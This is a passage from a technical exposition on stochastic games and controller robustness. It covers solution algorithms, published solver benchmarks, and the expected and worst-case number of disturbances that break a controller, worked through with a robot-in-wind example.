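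The program has to minimise v_l and v_r, because the controller's values are maxima, and maximise v_j, because the opponent's value is a minimum. Minimising the sum of all three gives v_j = 0 instead of 0.4, and maximising it sets all three to 1. Minimising v_l + v_r − v_j doesn't determine v_j either, because the objective is 0.7 for every v_j from 0.4 to 0.7. Other weights would work here, but in a larger game the right weights depend on how the states influence one another under the choices the program is meant to find.

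Condon solved this by replacing the linear objective with a quadratic one, which Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)*. A state with value v, whose two actions have values x and y, contributes (v − x)(v − y) to the objective. The inequalities make both factors non-negative at the controller's states and both non-positive at the opponent's, so the product is never negative, and it is zero only if v equals x or y. The program minimises the sum of these products. If the sum is zero, every state's value equals the value of one of its actions.

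However, cycles again allow false solutions. At the junction, v_j = v_l = v_r = 1 also makes every product zero. Condon therefore required a game without end components apart from the final states. One can turn any game into one of these by making each step end in failure with a tiny probability ε, and then recover the original value by rounding. But ε has to be below (1/4)ⁿ for a game with n states, which at 27 states is already smaller than the precision of ordinary floating-point numbers.

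Křetínský and colleagues removed this requirement by adding constraints that give each state in an end component the value of the best exit it can reach. Their method writes these constraints by going through all pairs of policies inside the component. This is practical for many small components, but a single component with 201 states was too large for it.

### Strategy iteration

The other approach, which Hoffman and Karp introduced in 1966, keeps the problem linear by fixing one player's policy at a time. For a reachability requirement, it works as follows:

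1. Start with a controller policy that cannot get stuck in a cycle, whatever the opponent does.
2. Solve the opponent's MDP, with a linear program or another method.
3. At each state, switch to another action if it is better according to these values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no action changes.

Suppose the robot at the left door can also take a passage to the right door, which it survives with probability 0.9. The first policy goes straight through both doors, and the opponent's MDP has values 0.4 at j and l and 0.7 at r. At l, the passage is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the controller switches to it. Solving the MDP again gives 0.63 at j and l. No further switch helps, so the algorithm stops. It always stops, because the guaranteed probability never falls from one round to the next and there are finitely many policies. For safety, the players exchange roles, and the algorithm improves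 the policy of the opponent, who wants to reach B.

For reachability, one can start from the trained controller and change its actions only where it could get stuck. If it needs no changes, the first round checks the trained controller itself, and later rounds show which decisions to improve.

Small errors in step 2 can make the algorithm stop at a policy that is far from optimal. Hartmanns and colleagues give a single-player example with two actions. The first leads to success with probability 0.1. The second can be repeated and eventually leads to success with probability 0.5, but each attempt ends the run with only a tiny probability δ. Measured against the current policy, switching to the second action seems to gain only 0.4δ. If δ is one millionth, an error of one millionth can hide this gain, and the algorithm stops at 0.1. To avoid this, step 2 can compute lower and upper bounds on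 the value of each action and stop once the two ranges no longer overlap, since this is enough to establish for certain which action is better.

### Published comparisons

In a 2022 journal article, Křetínský and colleagues compared value iteration, strategy iteration and quadratic programming on 34 games. Condon's original quadratic program finished within 15 minutes on only three. The improved version, which still allows at most two actions per state, solved 19 with Gurobi but only seven with CPLEX, another commercial solver. The following table gives some of the running times in seconds. In these runs, strategy iteration used value iteration to solve the opponent's MDP.

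| Model | States | Two-sided value iteration | Strategy iteration | Improved quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 34,954 | 2 | under 1 | over 900 |
| Energy management | 62,245 | 5 | 5 | over 900 |
| AV15_15_2, a large benchmark | 480,464 | over 900 | 825 | over 900 |
| 1,000 small end components | 3,002 | 151 | over 900 | 7 |
| One large end component | 20,003 | 226 | over 900 | over 900 |
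| Very slow convergence | 61 | over 900 | over 900 | under 1 |

Value iteration and strategy iteration performed similarly on most models, and a model's structure affected performance more than its size did. The last three rows are artificial cases. In the final row, strategy iteration failed only because it used value iteration to solve the MDP. The quadratic program solved that model but gave a wrong answer when the model's chains were one state longer.

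*Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* later found that strategy iteration with exact linear programs for the opponent's MDP kept up with approximate methods on randomly generated games. But these games had few states, which suits linear programs, and very small probabilities, which slow down value iteration. On larger models, another exact method often took half the time or less. It splits the game into parts that play cannot re-enter once it leaves, and solves the last part first. In each part, it guesses both players' policies from value iteration, solves the resulting Markov chain exactly and checks whether either player could do better by switching policies. Even when value iteration used the old, unreliable stopping rule, the guess was right in more than 99 per cent of cases.

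For a fixed controller, comparisons on MDPs are more relevant. Hartmanns and colleagues tested 80 problems, 35 about probabilities and 45 about expected totals, with a time limit of 15 minutes:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration without an error bound (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| LP with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| LP with HiGHS, the fastest open-source solver | 38 | 1 | 41 |
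| LP with SoPlex, exact | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| LP with Z3, exact | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Two versions of value iteration with error bounds solved 77 problems in Storm without a wrong answer, so they are a better default than a linear program. Splitting the model into parts and starting from rough estimates helped the linear programming solvers, but they were still slower on most problems. When exact results are needed, policy iteration, the one-player form of strategy iteration, is usually faster than an exact linear program.

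The ranking changed on 200 models from a system that monitors risk while a machine is running. Value iteration was wrong on many of them, and linear programming and policy iteration both did clearly better. These models have many transitions back to the initial state, so a run can return there many times before it ends. A controller that recovers from nearly every disturbance can produce the same pattern, so an exact check is especially worthwhile for controllers that seem robust.

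## The average number of disturbances that breaks a controller

Two gusts in every run make the robot fall half the time, but a probability of 0.3 is already enough to violate its safety requirement. An opponent that has to pay for its gusts could therefore hold some back. Grover and colleagues define the expected breaking point of a controller π as the smallest average number of disturbances per run with which an opponent can break it:

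EB(π) = inf E(number of disturbances in a run),

where E is the expected value and the infimum is over all opponents that make π violate its requirement. If there is no such opponent, the controller is unbreakable.

There may be no largest average number of disturbances that a controller withstands. For example, the robot withstands every average below 1.1 gusts but not 1.1 itself, as the next calculation shows. If its requirement were "at least 0.7" instead of "above 0.7", it would also withstand 1.1 gusts, and the same calculation would give the largest average it withstands.

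### The cheapest way to make the robot fall

The dual program of the previous section maximises the failure probability. To find the breaking point, we keep its flow equations, turn the failure probability into a constraint and minimise the number of disturbances. For the robot, y₁ and y₂ again count the undisturbed moves and the gusts at c, and y₃ and y₄ count them at e:

- minimise y₂ + y₄
- subject to y₁ + y₂ = 1 + y₃ and y₃ + y₄ = 0.2y₁ + y₂,
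- and 0.5y₄ ≥ 0.3, with no variable negative.

The last constraint requires at least 0.6 gusts at e on average. As before, the two equations together give y₄ = 1 − 0.8y₁, so y₁ can be at most 0.5. The first equation gives y₂ = 1 + y₃ − y₁, and the total number of gusts is therefore

y₂ + y₄ = 2 + y₃ − 1.8y₁.

The average number of gusts per run is smallest when y₃ = 0 and y₁ = 0.5. Then y₂ = 0.5 and y₄ = 0.6, so the average is 1.1.

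These numbers again give the opponent's policy, which is to send a gust half the time at c and every time at e. The robot gets to e in half of all runs because of a gust and in another tenth because it slips by itself. It falls in half of the runs that reach e, which is 0.3 of the total. An opponent that sends gusts with the same probability at every step needs about 1.45 gusts per run to make the robot fall as often, so good timing reduces the number of gusts needed by about a quarter.

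Planning researchers call this a stochastic shortest path problem, in which a planner wants to reach a target at the lowest expected cost. The version in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) lets the planner miss the target with probability at most ε, because accepting some failures can allow a route with a much lower expected cost. Here the opponent is the planner, the robot's fall is the target, and ε is p, the highest allowed probability that the robot escapes.

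The average of 1.1 gusts includes those in runs that the robot survives. Some versions of the problem count only the gusts in runs that reach the target, which would give 0.55 for the same attack. Counting every gust is the right choice if the opponent can't know in advance which gusts will succeed.

The general program of Grover and colleagues uses inequalities instead of flow equations. The expected number of departures from a state may be smaller than the expected number of arrivals, and the difference is the probability that the opponent stops sending disturbances there. Suppose a patrol robot circles forever when undisturbed, and its only final state is a fall. Equations would require every run to end in a final state, so the opponent would have to knock the robot over every time. With inequalities, the opponent can leave most runs alone.

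### Counts above 1

Grover and colleagues describe each variable as the probability of picking an action in a state, with a value between 0 and 1. This is imprecise, because Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) prove in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that each variable is the expected number of times the action is picked in that state.

The difference affects the result when a disturbance may need several attempts. Suppose a gust at e makes the robot fall with probability 0.25, takes it to G with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves it at e. The robot then faces two gusts on average each time it arrives at e. The attack that needs the fewest gusts on average has y₄ = 1.2 and uses 1.7 in total. Someone who mistook the variables for probabilities and capped them at 1 would limit the chance of a fall to 0.25. The program would then have no solution, and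 the robot would wrongly seem unbreakable.

### Why the cheapest attack is random

The opponent usually needs to randomise to minimise the average number of disturbances, though it never needs to for the worst failure probability. This is because a deterministic attack can rarely hit the required failure probability exactly. If the opponent leaves the robot undisturbed at c, it can make the robot fall with probability at most 0.1, using 0.2 gusts on average. If it sends a gust at c, it can raise the probability to 0.5, but it then uses 2 gusts on average. No deterministic attack, even with memory, achieves a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 with an average of fewer than 2 gusts. Choosing between the two attacks with a fair coin achieves a probability of 0.3 with 1.1 gusts on average.

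Etessami and colleagues show the same effect in a small MDP with two goals. One action reaches the first goal with probability 0.6, and another reaches the second with probability 0.8. A player can get any weighted average of the actions' results by randomising over them. They also prove that a randomised policy needs no memory when the objectives are probabilities of reaching final states. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of linear program to maximise the probability of one goal while keeping the probability of another above a threshold.

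The breaking point is less sensitive to the permitted failure probability when that probability is low. Between 10 and 50 per cent, the opponent needs on average 0.045 more gusts for each additional percentage point of failure. Below 10 per cent it needs only 0.02 more, because it can wait for the robot to slip by itself. Relaxing the permitted failure probability from 5 to 10 per cent would therefore raise the breaking point only from 0.1 to 0.2 gusts.

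Engineers can also use the breaking point to choose between controllers. Suppose a cautious controller never slips to the edge, but its move at c succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the robot at c. Without wind, it takes 2 steps on average instead of 1.5. The robot now reaches e only when the opponent uses a gust at c, so the opponent needs on average 0.6 gusts at c and 0.6 at e. The breaking point rises only from 1.1 to 1.2, while the walk without wind takes a third longer.

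If the controller has not yet been chosen, finding the one with the highest breaking point means solving a two-player shortest path problem. According to Grover and colleagues, current algorithms only approximate the answer.

### Keeping the robot from its goal

For a reachability requirement, the opponent has to keep the machine out of G with probability at least 1 − q. A run that never enters G eventually settles in an end component outside G. The opponent can keep the run in any of these components. Let Z be the set of components where it can do so without disturbances, and R the set where it must keep using them. (Grover and colleagues use B for both Z and the set of bad states.) For the robot, Z contains only the fallen state, and R contains the cycle between c and e.

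Standard reachability checks then give the highest probability with which the opponent can get the machine into Z, and into Z or R. There are three possible results:

- The probability for Z is at least 1 − q. A finite average number of disturbances breaks the controller, and the linear program above computes it, with Z as the target.
- Even the probability for Z and R together is below 1 − q. The controller is unbreakable.
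- The probability for Z is too low, but the probability for Z and R together is high enough. The opponent can break the controller only by disturbing it for ever in some runs, so the average number is infinite.

If a controller with a safety objective can be broken, a finite average number of disturbances is enough, because the opponent needs no more disturbances after a fall.

Suppose the robot must reach G with probability above 0.4. The opponent then has to keep it from G with probability at least 0.6, and falls alone do so with probability at most 0.5. The opponent could keep the robot from G in every run by making it cycle between c and e forever, so the average number of gusts is infinite. If a wall sheltered c from the wind, the opponent could not force this cycle. Gusts at e alone would make the robot miss G with probability 0.1, so the controller would be unbreakable.

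To find Z, the formula of Grover and colleagues tests only maximal end components, those that are not part of a larger one, and puts one in Z if none of the controller's own moves can leave it. Suppose another kind of gust at e blows the robot into a niche, where it stays until a gust blows it back. The states c, e and the niche then form one maximal end component, and the robot's own move at c can leave it. The formula therefore puts the whole component in R, and the average comes out as infinite, although two gusts are enough to trap the robot in the niche for good. To avoid this, one can delete all disturbances first and look for end components among the remaining moves, which finds the niche as a separate component.

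### Disturbance frequency

When the number of disturbances is infinite, Grover and colleagues measure how often they occur. The disturbance frequency of a run is the share of disturbed steps among the first k steps, as k grows without limit. This share may never settle, for example if the opponent alternates between ever longer windy and calm spells, so the formal definition uses the limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) note in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* that every finite MDP has a memoryless deterministic policy that achieves the best long-run average, and that this policy's average has an ordinary limit.

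Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the opponent makes move a in state s. The shares add up to 1, and the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Under these constraints, the program finds the smallest total share of disturbances that keeps the machine in a component. In the robot's cycle, the gust at c and waiting at e each have a share of 0.5, which gives the frequency of 0.5 found earlier.

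Value iteration can compute the same number, but its usual stopping rule fails on the robot's cycle. Let t(c) and t(e) be the fewest gusts with which the opponent can keep the robot in the cycle for n steps from each place. As n increases, the pair (t(c), t(e)) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). That rule stops the program when all values grow by nearly the same amount in a round, since this amount is then close to the average. Here one value always grows by 1 and the other by 0, so the program never stops. To fix this, we can change the model so that the robot stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step. This doesn't affect the long-run share of time at each place, so the average remains the same. The pair now goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and both values grow by 0.5 in the second round.

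Ashok and colleagues give a counterexample to a stopping rule conjectured for general MDPs. They apply the simple rule only inside each end component, where all states have the same average, and then combine the results in a collapsed model.

### The collapsed model

A finite number of disturbances has no effect on a long-run average. The frequency of a run therefore depends only on where it settles, and the expected frequency of an attack is the sum, over all components, of the probability of settling there times the frequency needed to stay. The collapsed model keeps only this information:

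1. Compute the lowest frequency for each component in R.
2. Merge each of these components into a single state, keeping only the moves that can leave it.
3. Give each merged state an extra move, "stay", which leads to a new final state s₊ and costs as much as the component's frequency. All other moves are free.
4. Find the lowest expected cost of reaching Z or s₊ with probability at least 1 − q, using the same linear program as for safety.

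*Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) explains "stay" as committing to a component and receiving its value. In the original construction, "stay" led to s₊ with probability equal to this value and otherwise to a losing state, so the average became a probability of reaching s₊. Grover and colleagues already need the probability for the threshold 1 − q, so they represent the average as a cost instead.

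The robot's collapsed model has one merged state for c and e. The opponent can stay, at a cost of 0.5, or use the gust at e, which makes the robot fall half the time. (It can also leave the robot undisturbed at c, but this doesn't help.) If it stays with probability r, the robot misses its goal with probability

r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.5r.

To reach 0.6, r must be 0.2. The expected frequency is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Other requirements give the following breaking points:

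| G must be reached with probability above | Opponent must prevent it with probability | Average number of gusts | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | infinite | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | infinite | 0.3 |

The frequency rises gradually from zero, even though the number of gusts jumps from 2 to infinity. Just below 0.5, the opponent has to keep the robot in the cycle in only a tiny share of runs.

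The attack with r = 0.2 requires memory, because the opponent has to decide once whether to cycle for ever and then stick to that decision. If it tossed a new coin at every visit to e, the robot would eventually leave the cycle with probability 1, and the opponent would be back to a probability of at most 0.5. The best memoryless attack is to cycle in every run, at a frequency of 0.5. Grover and colleagues describe the best opponents for the expected breaking point as memoryless and randomised. For the robot, this is right when the average number of gusts is finite, but not for the frequency. Their algorithm still gives the correct frequency, because "stay" is a single irrevocable choice in the collapsed model.

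*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) corrected a similar mistake in an earlier paper on long-run averages. In its counterexample, a player can stay in one state or move permanently to another, and must spend half of its time in each on average. A memoryless player can't do this, because it either never leaves the first state or eventually leaves it with certainty. Brázdil and colleagues prove that two memory settings are always enough for expected averages, one for travelling to a component and one for staying there.

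They also give a linear program that makes the collapsed model unnecessary. Its variables are expected counts for the time before the run settles and long-run shares for the time afterwards. For each maximal end component, an equation makes the shares add up to the probability of settling there. In the robot's cycle, the shares add up to 0.2, and gusts account for half of that, again giving 0.1.

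### What an average can hide

An opponent limited to one gust per run can make the robot fall in only 10 per cent of runs, even though the controller's breaking point is 1.1. The attack that breaks the controller with the fewest gusts on average sends none in 40 per cent of runs, one in 10 per cent and two in 50 per cent, so it needs to be able to send a second gust. With the cautious controller, whose breaking point is only slightly higher, the robot never falls after a single gust.

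Two controllers can have the same average but very different weaknesses. Suppose each must keep its probability of falling below 0.1. A single gust makes the first controller fall with probability 0.1, and further gusts have no effect. The second controller is unharmed by nine gusts but always falls after ten. Breaking the first takes one gust in every run, while breaking the second takes ten gusts in a tenth of runs, so both have an expected breaking point of 1. If the wind never brings more than three gusts in a run, only the first controller can fall.

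Frequencies have the same problem. In the attack with an average frequency of 0.1, no run has that frequency. One run in five has a gust at every second step for ever, and the others have at most a few gusts. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server that offers 2,000 kilobytes per second to 20 per cent of its users and 20 kilobytes per second to the rest. The average of 416 is useful to the administrator, but no user gets that speed.

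The average is therefore most informative about many runs together. If 1,000 robots cross the corridor, the opponent needs about 1,100 gusts, distributed among the robots however it likes, to make 300 of them fall. The average is useful when an attacker must spend resources on each disturbance, or when a fleet operator wants to know how much interference the whole fleet can take. Grover and colleagues recommend it when disturbances are frequent, but warn that it can obscure rare critical situations in which a few disturbances are enough to cause failure.

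For a single machine, a limit on the number of disturbances in each run is more relevant than a limit on the average. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) contrasts minimising the expected cost with keeping the cost below a limit with high probability, and recommends the latter to anyone averse to risk. A limit on each run rules out attacks that use few disturbances in most runs and many in the rest.

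## The guaranteed number of disturbances that breaks a controller

An opponent that can send at most one gust per run makes the robot fall with probability 0.1, which its safety requirement allows. With two gusts per run the probability is 0.5, which is too high. Grover and colleagues call the number at which a controller first fails, here 2, its worst-case breaking point. For a controller π, this is

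WB(π) = min {k : some opponent breaks π with at most k disturbances on almost every run},

where "almost every" means with probability 1. The worst-case breaking point is infinite if the opponent can break the controller but no finite k is enough.

The worst-case breaking point is never below the expected breaking point, because an attack with at most k disturbances in every run also has at most k on average. The gap can be large. The two controllers compared at the end of the previous section both have an expected breaking point of 1, but their worst-case breaking points are 1 and 10.

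A controller with a worst-case breaking point of k meets its requirement in any weather that brings at most k − 1 disturbances per run, however badly timed. Suppose instead that a share δ of runs bring more than k − 1 disturbances, and let f be the greatest failure probability with k − 1. The machine then fails with probability at most f + δ, since at worst it fails in every run that exceeds the limit. For example, if the robot falls with probability at most 0.1 when there is one gust, and one run in 100 brings more than one, it falls with probability at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 overall. Engineers therefore need to estimate how often a run brings more than one gust, but not when the gusts come.

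### One linear program per disturbance

To find the breaking point, Grover and colleagues solve a sequence of linear programs, each allowing one more disturbance than the last. Let vᵢ(s) be the greatest probability of failure from state s when the opponent has i disturbances left. The program for i disturbances is

- minimise the sum of vᵢ(s) over all states s,
- subject to vᵢ(s) ≥ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · vᵢ(s′) for no disturbance,
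- and vᵢ(s) ≥ Σ Tᴰ(s, d, s′) · vᵢ₋₁(s′) for every disturbance d,
- with vᵢ(s) = 1 for bad states and no vᵢ(s) negative.

The program for i = 0 leaves out the constraints for disturbances. Moves by the environment, such as another vehicle choosing its route, don't count toward the number of disturbances, so their constraints use vᵢ on both sides.

These are the inequalities for the model with budget copies, but each program covers only one copy. A disturbance always leads to the copy below, whose values vᵢ₋₁ are already known. The opponent therefore only has to decide when to send its next disturbance. For the robot, the sequence is

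| Gusts allowed | Constraints at c | Constraints at e | Solution at c, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v₀(c) ≥ 0.2v₀(e) | v₀(e) ≥ v₀(c) | 0, 0 |
| 1 | v₁(c) ≥ 0.2v₁(e), v₁(c) ≥ 0 | v₁(e) ≥ v₁(c), v₁(e) ≥ 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| 2 | v₂(c) ≥ 0.2v₂(e), v₂(c) ≥ 0.5 | v₂(e) ≥ v₂(c), v₂(e) ≥ 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The sequence stops as soon as the value at the starting state reaches 1 − p, the failure limit. For the robot this limit is 0.3, so the sequence stops at two gusts. If the value reaches the limit with no gusts, the controller fails its requirement without any disturbance.

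The failure limit does not appear in the programs, so one sequence gives the breaking point for every limit. The robot's breaking point is 1 for limits up to 0.1 and 2 for limits above 0.1 and up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the controller is unbreakable. Two controllers can also have the same breaking point at one limit but different sequences. The cautious controller from the previous section, which never slips to the edge by itself, has the values 0, 0 and 0.5 at c. With a limit of 0.3, both it and the original controller have a breaking point of 2. With a limit of 0.1, its breaking point is still 2, but the original's is 1.

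Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, studied the same problem for costs in general, looking for the smallest budget with which a system can reach a target with a given probability. They put all the copies into one large program with otherwise the same constraints. Their budget restricts only the runs that reach the target, while Grover and colleagues restrict almost every run. For disturbances, both restrictions give the same number, because an opponent that has used up its budget can stop.

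### How long the sequence can get

When the model has no probabilities, a finite breaking point is always below the number of states. Neider and colleagues prove this by giving each state a rank, the fewest disturbances that can make the controller lose from there. States from which it loses without any disturbance have rank 0. Two steps then alternate. The first gives a state rank r + 1 if a disturbance there leads to a state of rank r. The second gives a state rank r if the controller cannot both win from there and avoid states of rank r or lower. The ranks have no gaps, so there cannot be more ranks than states.

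In a stochastic game, the opponent may have to repeat the same disturbance until it works. Suppose a patrol robot never stops and is safe when undisturbed, but each gust knocks it over with probability 0.001 and otherwise has no effect. After k gusts it has fallen with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which first exceeds 0.3 at k = 357, even though the model has only two states. If several gusts in a row had to succeed before the robot fell, the number of gusts needed would grow exponentially with the number of consecutive successes required.

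Ummels and Baier give an upper bound. Let Q be the greatest failure probability with unlimited disturbances, and let L be the failure limit. If Q is above L and each disturbance costs 1, the breaking point is at most

h · n · mⁿ,

where n is the number of states that are not final, m is the largest denominator of any transition probability, and h is −ln(Q − L) rounded up, but at least 1. The patrol robot has n = 1, m = 1,000 and h = 1, so the bound is 1,000, about three times the true number. For the corridor robot it is 2 · 2 · 5² = 100, although two gusts are enough. For a model with hundreds of states, the bound is useful only as proof that the sequence ends.

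Grover and colleagues suggest a more practical bound, the number of rounds that value iteration takes to pass the failure limit. Each round allows one more step, and a step can contain at most one disturbance. The bound is exact for both robots, but it can be far too high if the machine takes many undisturbed steps between disturbances.

### When the worst case equals the limit

If Q is below L, the controller meets its safety requirement against any number of disturbances. If Q is above L, some finite number breaks it. If Q equals L, a finite number may or may not be enough.

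Suppose a gust at e still knocks the robot down half the time, but otherwise returns it to c instead of carrying it to G. Its requirement is now very weak: the probability of not falling must be above 0, so the opponent has to make the fall certain. An unlimited opponent can do this by sending a gust at every step. With a limited budget, the greatest probability of a fall from c is

| Gusts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
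|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of falling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.875 |

Every two additional gusts halve the robot's chance of escape, but no finite number reduces it to zero, so the worst-case breaking point is infinite. The expected breaking point is 4, since each attempt to make the robot fall takes two gusts and succeeds half the time. The disturbance frequency is 0, because with probability 1 the robot falls after finitely many gusts.

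The sequence of programs would never end here, so we need another way to recognise this case. Grover and colleagues prove that if any finite number of disturbances is enough when Q = L, then an attack that uses each disturbance at most once is also enough. We can see why by assigning each state the smallest budget that lets the opponent achieve the same maximum from there as with unlimited disturbances. When the best attack with that budget disturbs a state, the opponent must be able to achieve the maximum from every possible next state with at least one disturbance fewer, or the attack would fall short. The budget needed falls with each disturbance and never rises on other steps, so the attack cannot disturb the same state twice.

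The sequence can thus stop once the budget equals the number of states in which disturbances are possible, which is 2 for the robot. With two gusts, the robot falls with probability 0.5 instead of 1, so no number of gusts guarantees a fall and the answer must be infinite.

Ummels and Baier also use their linear program in this case and try one budget after another. They can stop at n, because a finite answer is never larger when each disturbance costs 1. Two of their other results together give a method that needs no linear program once Q is known. They prove that the problem is equivalent to finding the smallest budget that makes success certain in a modified model, and their algorithm for that second problem resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The combined method has three steps:

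1. Remove every move that would lower the greatest achievable failure probability.
2. Give the value 0 to the bad states and to all states from which failure is impossible.
3. Find states with a remaining move that is certain to lead to states with values, if necessary after some free moves. Give each the highest of those values plus the cost of the move. Handle low values first and repeat.

For the original robot with a limit of exactly 0.5, the first step removes waiting at c. B and G get the value 0. The gust at e leads only to B and G, so e gets the value 1. The gust at c leads to e, so c gets the value 2, which is the breaking point. In the version where a gust can return the robot to c, the gust at e leads to B or c, so e can't get a value until c has one. The only remaining move at c leads to e, so neither state ever gets a value and the breaking point is infinite.

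Rounding can hide this case. After 40 gusts, the robot's chance of escape is 2⁻²⁰, just below one millionth, so a program that ignores differences smaller than one millionth would report a breaking point of 40. The distinction matters little in practice, because the breaking point is 14 if the failure limit is 0.99 instead of 1. The infinite result is therefore weak evidence that the controller is robust.

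### Worst-case frequency

For a reachability requirement, the same sequence of programs works if the bad states are replaced by Z, the set of components where the opponent can keep the machine without disturbances. Let R be the set of components where the opponent has to keep disturbing the machine to hold it there. If the opponent cannot reach Z often enough but can reach Z or R often enough, the breaking point is infinite. In that case, the worst-case frequency is the smallest f for which some opponent breaks the controller with a disturbance frequency of at most f on almost every run.

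The word "almost" matters here. Suppose the opponent sends a gust at every visit to one state, where the robot stays with probability 0.1 and otherwise spends one undisturbed step elsewhere before returning. A run in which the robot always stays has a disturbance frequency of 1 but probability 0. In almost every run, the frequency is 10/19, which Grover and colleagues also give in a similar example. For a finite number of disturbances, "almost" makes no difference, because a run that exceeds k disturbances does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of steps that can happen has positive probability.

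To compute the worst-case frequency, the algorithm first finds the lowest frequency that keeps the machine in each component, which is 0 for components in Z. It then repeatedly removes the component with the highest frequency and recomputes the greatest probability of reaching one of the remaining components. When this probability drops below 1 − q, the last component removed was necessary, so its frequency is the worst-case frequency.

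For example, a transport robot drifts into one of three yards before it can reach its goal. The opponent can keep it in any of them for ever:

| Yard | Probability of drifting there | Frequency needed to keep it there |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The robot must reach its goal with probability above 0.4, so the opponent has to stop it with probability at least 0.6. Without the south yard, the opponent can still stop the robot with probability 0.7. Without the middle yard as well, that probability falls to 0.3, below the required 0.6, so the worst-case frequency is 0.25. The expected frequency is lower, at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.105, because the opponent can let some robots leave the middle yard and because the average includes runs that it does not disturb.

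The corridor robot has these worst-case values:

| G must be reached with probability above | Gusts per run that break the controller | Worst-case frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | infinite | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, falls alone are not enough, so the opponent has to keep the robot in the cycle between c and e in some runs. The expected frequencies were 0.1 in the first of these rows, where most runs had only a few gusts, and 0.3 in the second, where some did. The worst-case frequency is 0.5 however rare the cycling runs are. It describes how frequent disturbances may be in a single run, so it suits an engineer who knows the highest rate of disturbances that one machine can encounter.

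The opponent needs no memory to achieve the worst-case frequency, because it can cycle in every run without changing the highest frequency among all runs. For the best attack on the average, the opponent had to remember whether it had decided to cycle.

### Opponents that count

When the number of disturbances is limited, the opponent may have to remember how many it has left. It doesn't need to remember anything else, because in the model with budget copies, the state and the remaining budget determine its best move.

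Against the original robot, even this is unnecessary. An opponent that sends a gust at every visit to c and e sends at most two, because the gust at e ends the run. In the version where a gust at e can return the robot to c, a memoryless opponent that ever sends gusts at e might have to send any number of them, so no finite budget is enough. The best move at c also depends on how many gusts are left. With three left, the opponent should send one at c at once, but with one left it should wait, because it needs that gust at e.

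### Controllers that count

A controller can benefit from counting too. Consider a machine with three states:

- At s₀ the controller has no choice, and the machine moves to s. A disturbance at s₀ makes it fail with probability 0.5, and otherwise it also moves to s.
- At s the controller chooses between action a, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise succeeds, and action b, which leads to t. No disturbance is possible at s.
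- At t the machine succeeds if undisturbed, but a disturbance makes it fail.

The opponent has one disturbance, and the failure limit is 0.51. If the controller always picks a, the opponent disturbs s₀ and the machine fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the controller always picks b, the opponent waits and disturbs t, and the machine always fails.

A single disturbance can break any memoryless controller, even one that randomises. Let β be the probability that the controller picks b. Disturbing s₀ gives a failure probability of 0.55 − 0.05β, and disturbing t gives 0.1 + 0.9β. Keeping the first below 0.51 requires β to be above 0.8, but keeping the second below 0.51 requires β to be below about 0.46, so no β does both.

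A controller that tracks the remaining budget can pick b if the opponent has already used its disturbance and a if it has not. The machine then fails with probability 0.5 or 0.1, depending on whether the opponent disturbs s₀, so this controller survives. Grover and colleagues give their own example, in which a controller needs a counter to reach a breaking point of 2.

In games without probabilities, counting disturbances brings no such advantage for many requirements. Neider and colleagues show that for parity conditions, a general class of requirements about what happens infinitely often, a single memoryless controller is as resilient as possible from every state. Its best plan is to avoid states of lower rank where it can, whatever has happened so far. With a failure limit, the controller must also decide how much risk to accept now, which depends on how much harm the opponent can still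 do.

The controller must detect disturbances to count them. In the model of Neider and colleagues, it can do so by comparing the intended state with the state it reached. It misses only disturbances that had no effect, which it can safely ignore. This comparison does not work for the machine above, because the machine can reach s with or without a disturbance. Without a way to sense the disturbance directly, such as a wind gauge, the controller has the same information at s in both cases, so it does no better than a memoryless controller. Grover and colleagues avoid the problem by letting policies depend on past actions, including disturbances.

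Engineers could give a trained feed-forward network the count as an extra input and include the count in the model's state. The count has to be reliable, because an opponent that can falsify it could make the network choose b too early.

### Finding the controller that is hardest to break

So far the controller was fixed, except in the last example. To find the controller with the highest worst-case breaking point, one solves the game with budget copies for 0 disturbances, then 1, then 2, and so on. The controller now minimises the failure probability, and the opponent maximises it. With i disturbances left, the value of an action is the worse of two results: carrying it out and continuing with i, or suffering a disturbance and continuing with i − 1. For the machine with three states, this gives the following failure probabilities:

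| Disturbances left | From t | From s | Best action at s | From s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | a | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | a | 0.55 |

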